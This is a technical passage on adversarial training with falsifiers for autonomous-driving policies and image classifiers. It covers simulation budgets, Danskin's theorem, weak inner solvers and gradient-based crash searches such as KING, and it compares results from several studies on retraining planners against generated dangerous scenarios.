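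| Objective | ρ below 0 | ρ below 0 | Highest loss | Highest average loss over many views |
| Stops | At the first violation or after 1,500 runs | After supplying 10 traces | After a fixed number of steps | After a fixed number of rounds |
| Gradients | None | None | Exact | Estimated from the losses |
| One query | A 50-second simulated drive | A simulated drive of up to 20 seconds | One pass forward and back through the classifier | One rendered image |
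| Number of searches | One per requirement and trial | One every 10 training iterations | One per image per epoch | One per object, then one per category per epoch |
| Output | One counterexample | 10 traces | One altered image | A distribution of viewpoints |

A falsifier's counterexample has to be a confirmed violation because an engineer will study it. An inner solver has to produce millions of examples during training, using little compute for each, but no one needs to inspect them, and they only have to update the weights in a useful direction.

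### Why a falsifier cannot run for every example

Suppose training runs for 100 epochs on 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set. If a falsifier runs 1,500 simulations on each example in each epoch, training needs 50,000 × 100 × 1,500 = 7.5 billion simulations. Worst-of-10 sampling would need 50 million image evaluations, which take under three hours at 5,000 images a second.

Four methods reduce the number of runs, and the experiments described earlier used all of them in some form. The table applies them one after another, assuming the 3.6 minutes per run that AV-Fuzzer needed for Apollo.

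| Change | Simulator runs | Time on one simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 billion | 51,000 years |
| Train on 400 scenarios, as CAT did | 60 million | 411 years |
| Search only every tenth epoch | 6 million | 41 years |
| Store the results and restart from them, which cuts later searches to a fifth | 1.7 million | 11 years |
| Search a surrogate and simulate only its ten best candidates | 40,000 | 100 days |

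With 100 simulators in parallel, the runs in the last row take a day. These figures leave out the runs needed to build the surrogate and train the policy. Each saving also weakens the search. A policy can overfit to 400 scenarios, stored counterexamples go out of date as the weights change, and a search on a surrogate misses failures that the surrogate does not reproduce.

### The first violation or the worst one

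One counterexample is enough to show that a system breaks its specification, so a tester who only wants to know whether it does should use the remaining runs to test another requirement. In min-max training, however, stopping at the first counterexample can miss the worst case.

Suppose a policy fails in two kinds of scenario. Cut-ins fill 5% of the parameter box and have robustness ρ = −0.3, while encounters with a lorry parked round a bend fill 0.1% and have ρ = −8. A random search that stops at its first violation returns a cut-in 98% of the time. If training then fixes the cut-ins, the lowest ρ is still −8 because the lorry failures remain.

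The next search has to find the lorry, which takes about 1,000 random runs on average. If it succeeds and training fixes that failure too, the falsifier returns nothing more. The smallest margin might then be a centimetre, but training has no example it can use to widen it.

Stopping early matters less if the goal is only a non-negative margin everywhere. Every counterexample then shows a condition the policy must still meet, and training can handle these conditions in any order. Wang and colleagues designed their loop for this goal, and it repeats until the policy no longer violates the specification. A trainer who wants the largest possible margin should let the falsifier use its whole budget and return the run with the lowest ρ, which Abbas and colleagues' sampler can already do.

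### Danskin's theorem and weak maximizers

Adversarial training treats the perturbation it has found as fixed, and adjusts the weights as if the perturbation did not depend on them. The justification comes from a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 in a book on allocating weapons. Write the worst-case loss as

$$F(w) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} L(w, \theta)$$

and let Θ*(w) be the set of all θ that reach this maximum. Suppose that Θ is compact (closed and bounded, like a box that includes its edges), that L is continuous, and that its gradient with respect to w exists and is continuous in both w and θ. Then the slope of F in any direction d is

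$$F'(w; d) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta^*(w)} \nabla_w L(w, \theta) \cdot d$$

If only one θ* maximizes L(w, θ), then ∇F(w) = ∇L(w, θ*), with the gradient taken with respect to the weights alone. Training does not require differentiating through the search, so a black-box falsifier works as well as gradient ascent if it finds the maximum.

Simulators often break these conditions, since a jump in ρ makes L discontinuous in θ. The theorem also assumes that training lowers the same loss that the search raises, so it does not cover Wang and colleagues' loop, in which the policy learned from a separate reward. Even for images, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, because the solver does not find the exact maximum, though training seems to work in practice.

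*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version for losses with kinks, and a one-parameter example of what goes wrong when the solver is weak. In the notation used here, the weight is w, the adversary picks θ between −1 and 1, and the loss is

$$L(w, \theta) = \max(w\theta, 0)^2$$

At w = 1 the worst choice is θ = 1, where the loss is 1 and the training gradient, 2wθ², is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls from 1 to 0.8, closer to its best value of 0. A solver that returns θ = 0.5 gives a gradient of 0.5, so the weight moves only to 0.95. A solver that returns θ = 0 gives a gradient of 0, and training stops although the worst-case loss is still 1.

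Gradient ascent makes this last mistake whenever it starts at or below 0, because the loss is flat there. With random starting points, it gets stuck half the time. Taking the best of ten random draws almost never leads to this mistake, and the resulting training gradient averages about 70% of the correct one.

A weak solver can also reverse the direction of training. Suppose the only weight is a car's braking strength b, and there are two scenarios. In the first, the car ahead stops, and the loss is 1.5 − 2b. In the second, a car follows close behind, and the loss is b + 0.3. At b = 0.1 the losses are 1.3 and 0.4, so the car should brake harder. If the solver returns the second scenario, training makes the car brake more gently, which raises the worst-case loss.

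Finding the true maximum does not always help either. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a step against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample. The problem arises when several maximizers tie. To see it in the braking example, add the car's reaction delay r as another weight:

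$$L_{\text{ahead}} = 1.2 - 2b + r, \qquad L_{\text{behind}} = b + r$$

At b = 0.4 and r = 0.3, both losses are 0.7. A gradient descent step on the loss for the car ahead, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves b to 0.6 and r to 0.2. This lowers that loss to 0.2 but raises the loss for the car behind to 0.8, so the worst case is worse. Reducing only the delay r to 0.2 would have lowered both losses to 0.6. Training tends to create such ties because it lowers the highest loss until another equals it.

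Latorre and colleagues' remedy is to combine the gradients from several adversarial examples. Here, adding a third of the gradient for the car ahead to two-thirds of the gradient for the car behind gives a step that changes only the delay. On CIFAR-10, they found that their method improved robustness faster early in training. But standard training still did better on networks with two common components, rectified linear units and batch normalization, and they say that current theory can't explain why.

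Falsifiers that collect many different counterexamples, such as Dynasto, could supply the set of examples that this remedy needs. None of the studies covered here has tested this combination. Even a strong inner solver would not guarantee that training converges. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that training may never converge if the attacker and a linear classifier take turns playing their best responses, even though a robust solution exists.

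### Training on requirements for whole runs

Falsification can give training a more precise definition of failure. Wang and colleagues give the example of a traffic rule that forbids overtaking on the right except in congestion. Whether a car has broken this rule depends on a sequence of events, which is hard to express as a reward at each moment but easy to express in temporal logic. They left such rules to future work, so the benefit of training with complicated specifications is still only a proposal.

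The main objection to training on ρ is that its gradient ignores most of a run. "Always" takes the minimum margin over every moment, so in a 20-second run at 25 steps per second, the gradient depends on only one of 500 margins. A moment that was nearly as bad contributes nothing to training. "Or" makes this worse because it takes the larger of its parts' margins, so the other part has no effect on the gradient, as happened with engine speed and road speed in the transmission benchmark, where engine speed hid road speed.

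A standard repair is to replace the minimum with a smooth version:

$$\tilde{\rho} = -\frac{1}{k} \ln \sum_t e^{-k\rho_t}$$

For margins of 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0 metres and k = 10, the result is 1.97 metres. The first moment now gets 73% of the gradient and the second 27%. But the sign of the smooth value can be wrong, because the value can be too low by up to ln(n)/k for n moments. With 500 moments and k = 10, that is 0.62 metres, so a run that passes by half a metre may count as a violation. A larger k reduces the error but concentrates the gradient on one moment again.

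The objection does not affect black-box falsifiers, which use only the value of ρ. It also matters less if the policy is trained by reinforcement learning or by copying an expert, since neither method differentiates ρ.

### Global search and failure volume

Training on a few physical parameters benefits from global search, as Engstrom and colleagues found with rotations and shifts. But with thousands of pixels or hundreds of steering commands, gradient-based search works better if gradients are available.

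Falsification research also has ways to estimate how much of the box still fails. A trainer could run Part-X on successive versions of a policy and stop when the upper bound on its falsification volume drops below a target. This is only a proposal. The closest experiment is by Chakraborty and colleagues, who compared an aircraft taxiing network's failure region before and after retraining.

Such a bound is only as reliable as the model used to compute it. Part-X, for example, wrongly gave a bound of zero for the chain of cars. Volume also counts every scenario in the box equally, however unlikely. For high-dimensional scenarios, testing each version of the policy on the same random sample would give a cruder measure that is harder to misread.

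### KING and gradients through traffic

Adversarial machine learning's most direct contribution to falsification is the gradient. In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) examined whether gradients can help find crashes without a fully differentiable driving simulator. They attacked two driving systems in CARLA. AIM-BEV plans from a map-like view of the true positions of nearby vehicles, and TransFuser uses a camera and a laser scanner.

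The search adjusts the throttle and steering of one, two or four other cars at each of 80 steps, which cover 20 seconds. With four cars, that makes 640 numbers. KING works as follows:

1. Start from an ordinary scenario in which a rule-based program drives the other cars, and use its controls as the first guess.
2. Simulate the scenario. The ego vehicle reacts to the other cars throughout.
3. Compute a cost. It falls as the nearest of the other cars gets closer to the ego vehicle, and rises if the other cars approach each other or the edge of the road.
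4. Compute how the cost depends on every control, adjust the controls to lower it, and simulate again.
5. Stop at a collision with the ego vehicle. If another car leaves the road or two of them hit each other, the attempt does not count.

Step 4 uses a *kinematic bicycle model*, a few equations that predict a car's path from its speed and steering angle. For example, if the car accelerates by an extra 1 m/s² for one quarter-second step, it gains 0.25 m/s and is about 2.5 metres further on after ten seconds. The equations are differentiable, although CARLA is not.

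A control at step k affects the cost C in two ways:

$$\frac{dC}{da_k} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_{\text{other}}} \frac{ds_{\text{other}}}{da_k}}_{\text{the other car moves}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_{\text{ego}}} \frac{ds_{\text{ego}}}{da_k}}_{\text{the ego vehicle reacts}}$$

KING omits the second term, which runs through the rendered images and the driving network. Its gradient is therefore wrong whenever the ego vehicle would respond, but the next simulation includes the response, so the search can correct itself.

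Hanselmann and colleagues gave each method 180 seconds of GPU time on each of 80 routes. The table shows the share of routes on which it made AIM-BEV crash:

| Search | 1 other car | 2 other cars | 4 other cars | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 1.38 |
| Bayesian optimization | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 1.73 |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 1.40 |
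| Gradient with both terms | 78.8% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 3.27 |
| KING | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 1.90 |

Overall, KING succeeded on 82.5% of routes, and CMA-ES, the best black-box search, succeeded on 68.3%. The complete gradient did worse than KING's partial gradient because each iteration took longer, which allowed about 55 iterations in 180 seconds, compared with 95 for KING.

The gradient helped mainly on difficult routes. KING needed 7.8 seconds on average to find crashes on half of the routes, and CMA-ES needed 8.2. With one other car on the road, random search reached half slightly sooner than KING. A tester who needs only a few crashes would gain little from using gradients.

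KING also shows how to avoid the sparse gradients of ρ. Its cost uses the average distance over the run instead of the minimum, so every moment contributes to the gradient. However, average distance doesn't measure whether the requirement was violated, so a car that follows closely without touching can score better than one that arrives late and crashes.

KING shows that this approach can work even though rendering is not differentiable, which is half of the usual objection to it. CARLA's camera and laser images have no gradients, yet KING made TransFuser crash in at least 80% of the scenarios with four other cars. The other half of the objection is that contacts are not differentiable. KING never has to differentiate through a contact because its runs end at the first collision, but robots that walk or grasp objects make contact all the time. Hanselmann and colleagues also suspect that the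 gradient term KING omits will matter more against driving systems that react well, which would make KING least effective on the systems testers most need it for.

### Attacking a copy of the planner

*ReGentS* (2024) showed examples of the problems that KING caused without further constraints, and extended it to scenarios from real traffic. Other researchers combined gradients with learned models of traffic to make the attacks look more like real driving. *AdvDiffuser* (2024) uses the gradient of an adversarial reward to steer a diffusion model that generates the other cars' movements. In *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025), a similar method caused a collision in 38% of scenarios, compared with 25% for AdvSim, an earlier attack that optimizes each scenario separately. The newer method's attacking cars also left the road less often (11% against 16%),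 and it took half as long per scenario.

Researchers still use methods that don't compute gradients through the driving system. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) steers an attacker against a planner that it treats as a black box. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) changes only the starting positions and trains its scene generator by reinforcement learning, because its measure of danger has no gradient.

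KING's shortcut does not help if each simulation is too slow. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, had this problem with SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two planners that drive from six cameras. Rendering one 5.4-second clip took 1.4 GPU-hours. Searching with the real planner would have taken about 4,300 GPU-hours for 50 scenes, even without gradients.

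They searched a surrogate instead. It keeps the part of the planner that chooses a path, with its weights frozen, and replaces the camera processing with a small network that reads the true positions of the surrounding vehicles. In nearly 96% of both planners' collisions on the NeuroNCAP benchmark, the planner had detected the other vehicle, so the camera processing accounted for little of the problem. Searching the surrogate took about 30 GPU-hours for each planner, and rendering the 50 chosen scenes took another 70.

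To measure coverage, the search also kept a grid of 25 cells for each starting scene, defined by the angle of approach and the time gap between the two cars at the meeting point. Each cell stored the attack that came closest to the ego vehicle. This stopped the search from finding the same failure repeatedly, though only the closest attack from each grid went into the training set.

After fine-tuning on the 50 scenes, SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's fell from 37.5% to 19.2%. The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of expert label, which shows the planner what to do. Hand-written dangerous scenes lowered DiffusionDrive's rate to 34.3%, and using Seyam and colleagues' escape paths as labels for the same scenes lowered it to 30.8%. Replacing those scenes with attacks on DiffusionDrive's own surrogate lowered it by another 11.6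 points, to 19.2%. Attacks on SparseDrive helped DiffusionDrive about a third as much as attacks on DiffusionDrive itself.

Surrogates and targeted attacks have therefore both worked when tested in training. But the surrogates caught only 54% to 57% of the real planners' collisions on ordinary recorded scenes, and a failure that the surrogate misses will never enter the training set. The surrogates also raised false alarms. Before fine-tuning, one real planner hit the attacker in only 32 of its 50 rendered scenes, and the other in only 26 of 50. A tester would have to discard the other scenes, but a trainer can still use them as examples of how to keep a safe distance.

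### A network that generates failures

All these searches start again for each new scenario. In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) trained a network to produce failures on demand. They simulated a random set of scenarios, kept the 100 in which the system did worst, and used them to train a *generative adversarial network*. One part of this network, the generator, proposes scenario parameters. Another part is trained to distinguish these proposals from the 100 real failures, while the generator is trained to make the two indistinguishable.

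For a driving network in CARLA, the parameters were the camera's height, its pitch and the weather. One evaluation took 15 minutes, so the 1,000 random scenarios took 250 hours of simulation. After that, the generator could propose new failures with almost no further computation. The table shows the share of proposals that caused a failure in selected tasks. The right-hand column includes an extra round that adds the generator's proposals to the initial set.

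| Task | Random | Gaussian process | Generator | Generator, extra round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Driving round one curve | 18% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Drone racing, track set by 5 points | 16% | 44% | 86% | 92% |
| Detecting objects, average of 12 types | 46% | 45% | 75% | 81% |

With three parameters, the generator was no better than a Gaussian process fitted to the same 1,000 runs, but it did better in more complicated scenarios. The failures also showed that the driving network was sensitive to small changes in the camera's position and hardly affected by the weather.

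Hamdi and colleagues did not retrain the systems they attacked, so their results support learned generators only as a testing tool. A generator trained on one version of a system may be useless against the next, and running another 250 hours of simulation for each version is too slow for a training loop. For small image perturbations, where queries take little compute, *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) replaced the inner solver with a network. The network takes an image and outputs a distribution of harmful changes, so one network works for the whole training set.

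Reusing earlier solutions is a simpler way to save runs. VIAT does this during training, as does Mei and colleagues' pool of attacks. When a company updates its driving software, a tester could similarly start the new search from the old counterexamples. That would quickly show whether known faults are still there, but it would also draw the search back towards them, as happened with AV-Fuzzer. Reserving part of the budget for new random starts would limit this.

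### Attacking the retrained system again

Researchers in adversarial machine learning have learned not to trust a defence that has been tested only against old attacks. Dreossi and colleagues cite a paper in which Carlini and Wagner broke ten recently proposed defences. As a result, researchers usually run a new attack on a retrained model, using a search that takes the defence into account.

KING's training experiment shows why falsification needs the same practice. Hanselmann and colleagues collected about 300 crashes that a rule-based expert could avoid, kept a fifth of them for testing, and trained AIM-BEV on the expert's responses to the rest. In the test scenarios, the other cars repeated movements that KING had optimized against the original network, not the retrained one.

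| Further training | Crashes in KING's test scenarios | Crashes at hand-made intersections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary driving only | 57.1% | 19.5% |
| KING's scenarios only | 28.6% | 6.1% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% |

More training on ordinary driving removed 43% of the crashes in KING's scenarios but made the network no safer at the intersections. The extra training changed the car's timing, so some attacks tuned to the old timing no longer caused crashes. Anyone who tested the retrained network only on old counterexamples would have wrongly concluded that it was safer. The drop from 19.5% to 8.1% at the intersections is better evidence that KING's scenarios helped, because those tests did not depend on the original network.

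Neither test measures how easily a new search could make the retrained network crash. Seyam and colleagues also relied on existing benchmarks. Repeating their search would take about 100 GPU-hours per planner. They could probably reuse the network that stands in for the cameras, since fine-tuning changed only the part that chooses the path.

To evaluate a retrained system fairly, the tester needs the same two checks as for the braking networks. One is a new search with equal budgets on the old and new systems, and the other is a search with an algorithm not used in training. The tester should also adapt the search to the change, for example by starting the other cars closer if the new policy keeps longer gaps, and rerun the old counterexamples separately to check for faults that return.

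Parts of this procedure are established practice. Zhang and colleagues ran new attacks on their finished policies, and Nie and colleagues tried attacks from other methods. None of the studies covered here that used falsification in training ran the whole procedure.

The strongest objection is that such an evaluation has no natural end, because a harder search may always find something. Some of what it finds will be unavoidable crashes or errors in the simulator. Fixing the search budget in advance makes the comparison finite. Filtering out unsolvable scenarios removes many of the unavoidable crashes. Seyam and colleagues, for instance, required an escape path that cleared the attacker by 4 metres after a 1-second reaction delay, and rejected 15% of attacks. Detecting simulator errors requires repeating the scenarios in another simulator or on a track.

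### Improbable worst cases

Training against the worst case can also make a system worse in practice. Suppose one policy crashes only in a one-in-a-million scenario with ρ = −8, and another crashes only in a one-in-a-thousand scenario with ρ = −1. Min-max training selects the second policy, which crashes 1,000 times as often. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes balancing failure exposure against scenario plausibility as the central challenge for these searches. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge that not all of KING's scenarios are likely to be common in daily traffic.

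One remedy is for the search to account for how likely each scenario is, as adaptive stress testing does for aircraft and CAT does in training. This requires a good model of ordinary traffic, and errors in that model change which failures the system learns to avoid.

The other common remedy is to mix the worst cases with ordinary examples. In KING's experiment, training only on dangerous scenarios reduced the share of each intersection route that the car completed from 93.9% to 91.9%, while the mixture raised it to 94.4%. Seyam and colleagues made dangerous scenes about 14% of the training examples, and the planners' collision rates in ordinary driving hardly changed. VIAT also trained mostly on ordinary images. In all three cases, the researchers chose the proportion themselves rather than deriving it from how often the dangerous conditions occur.
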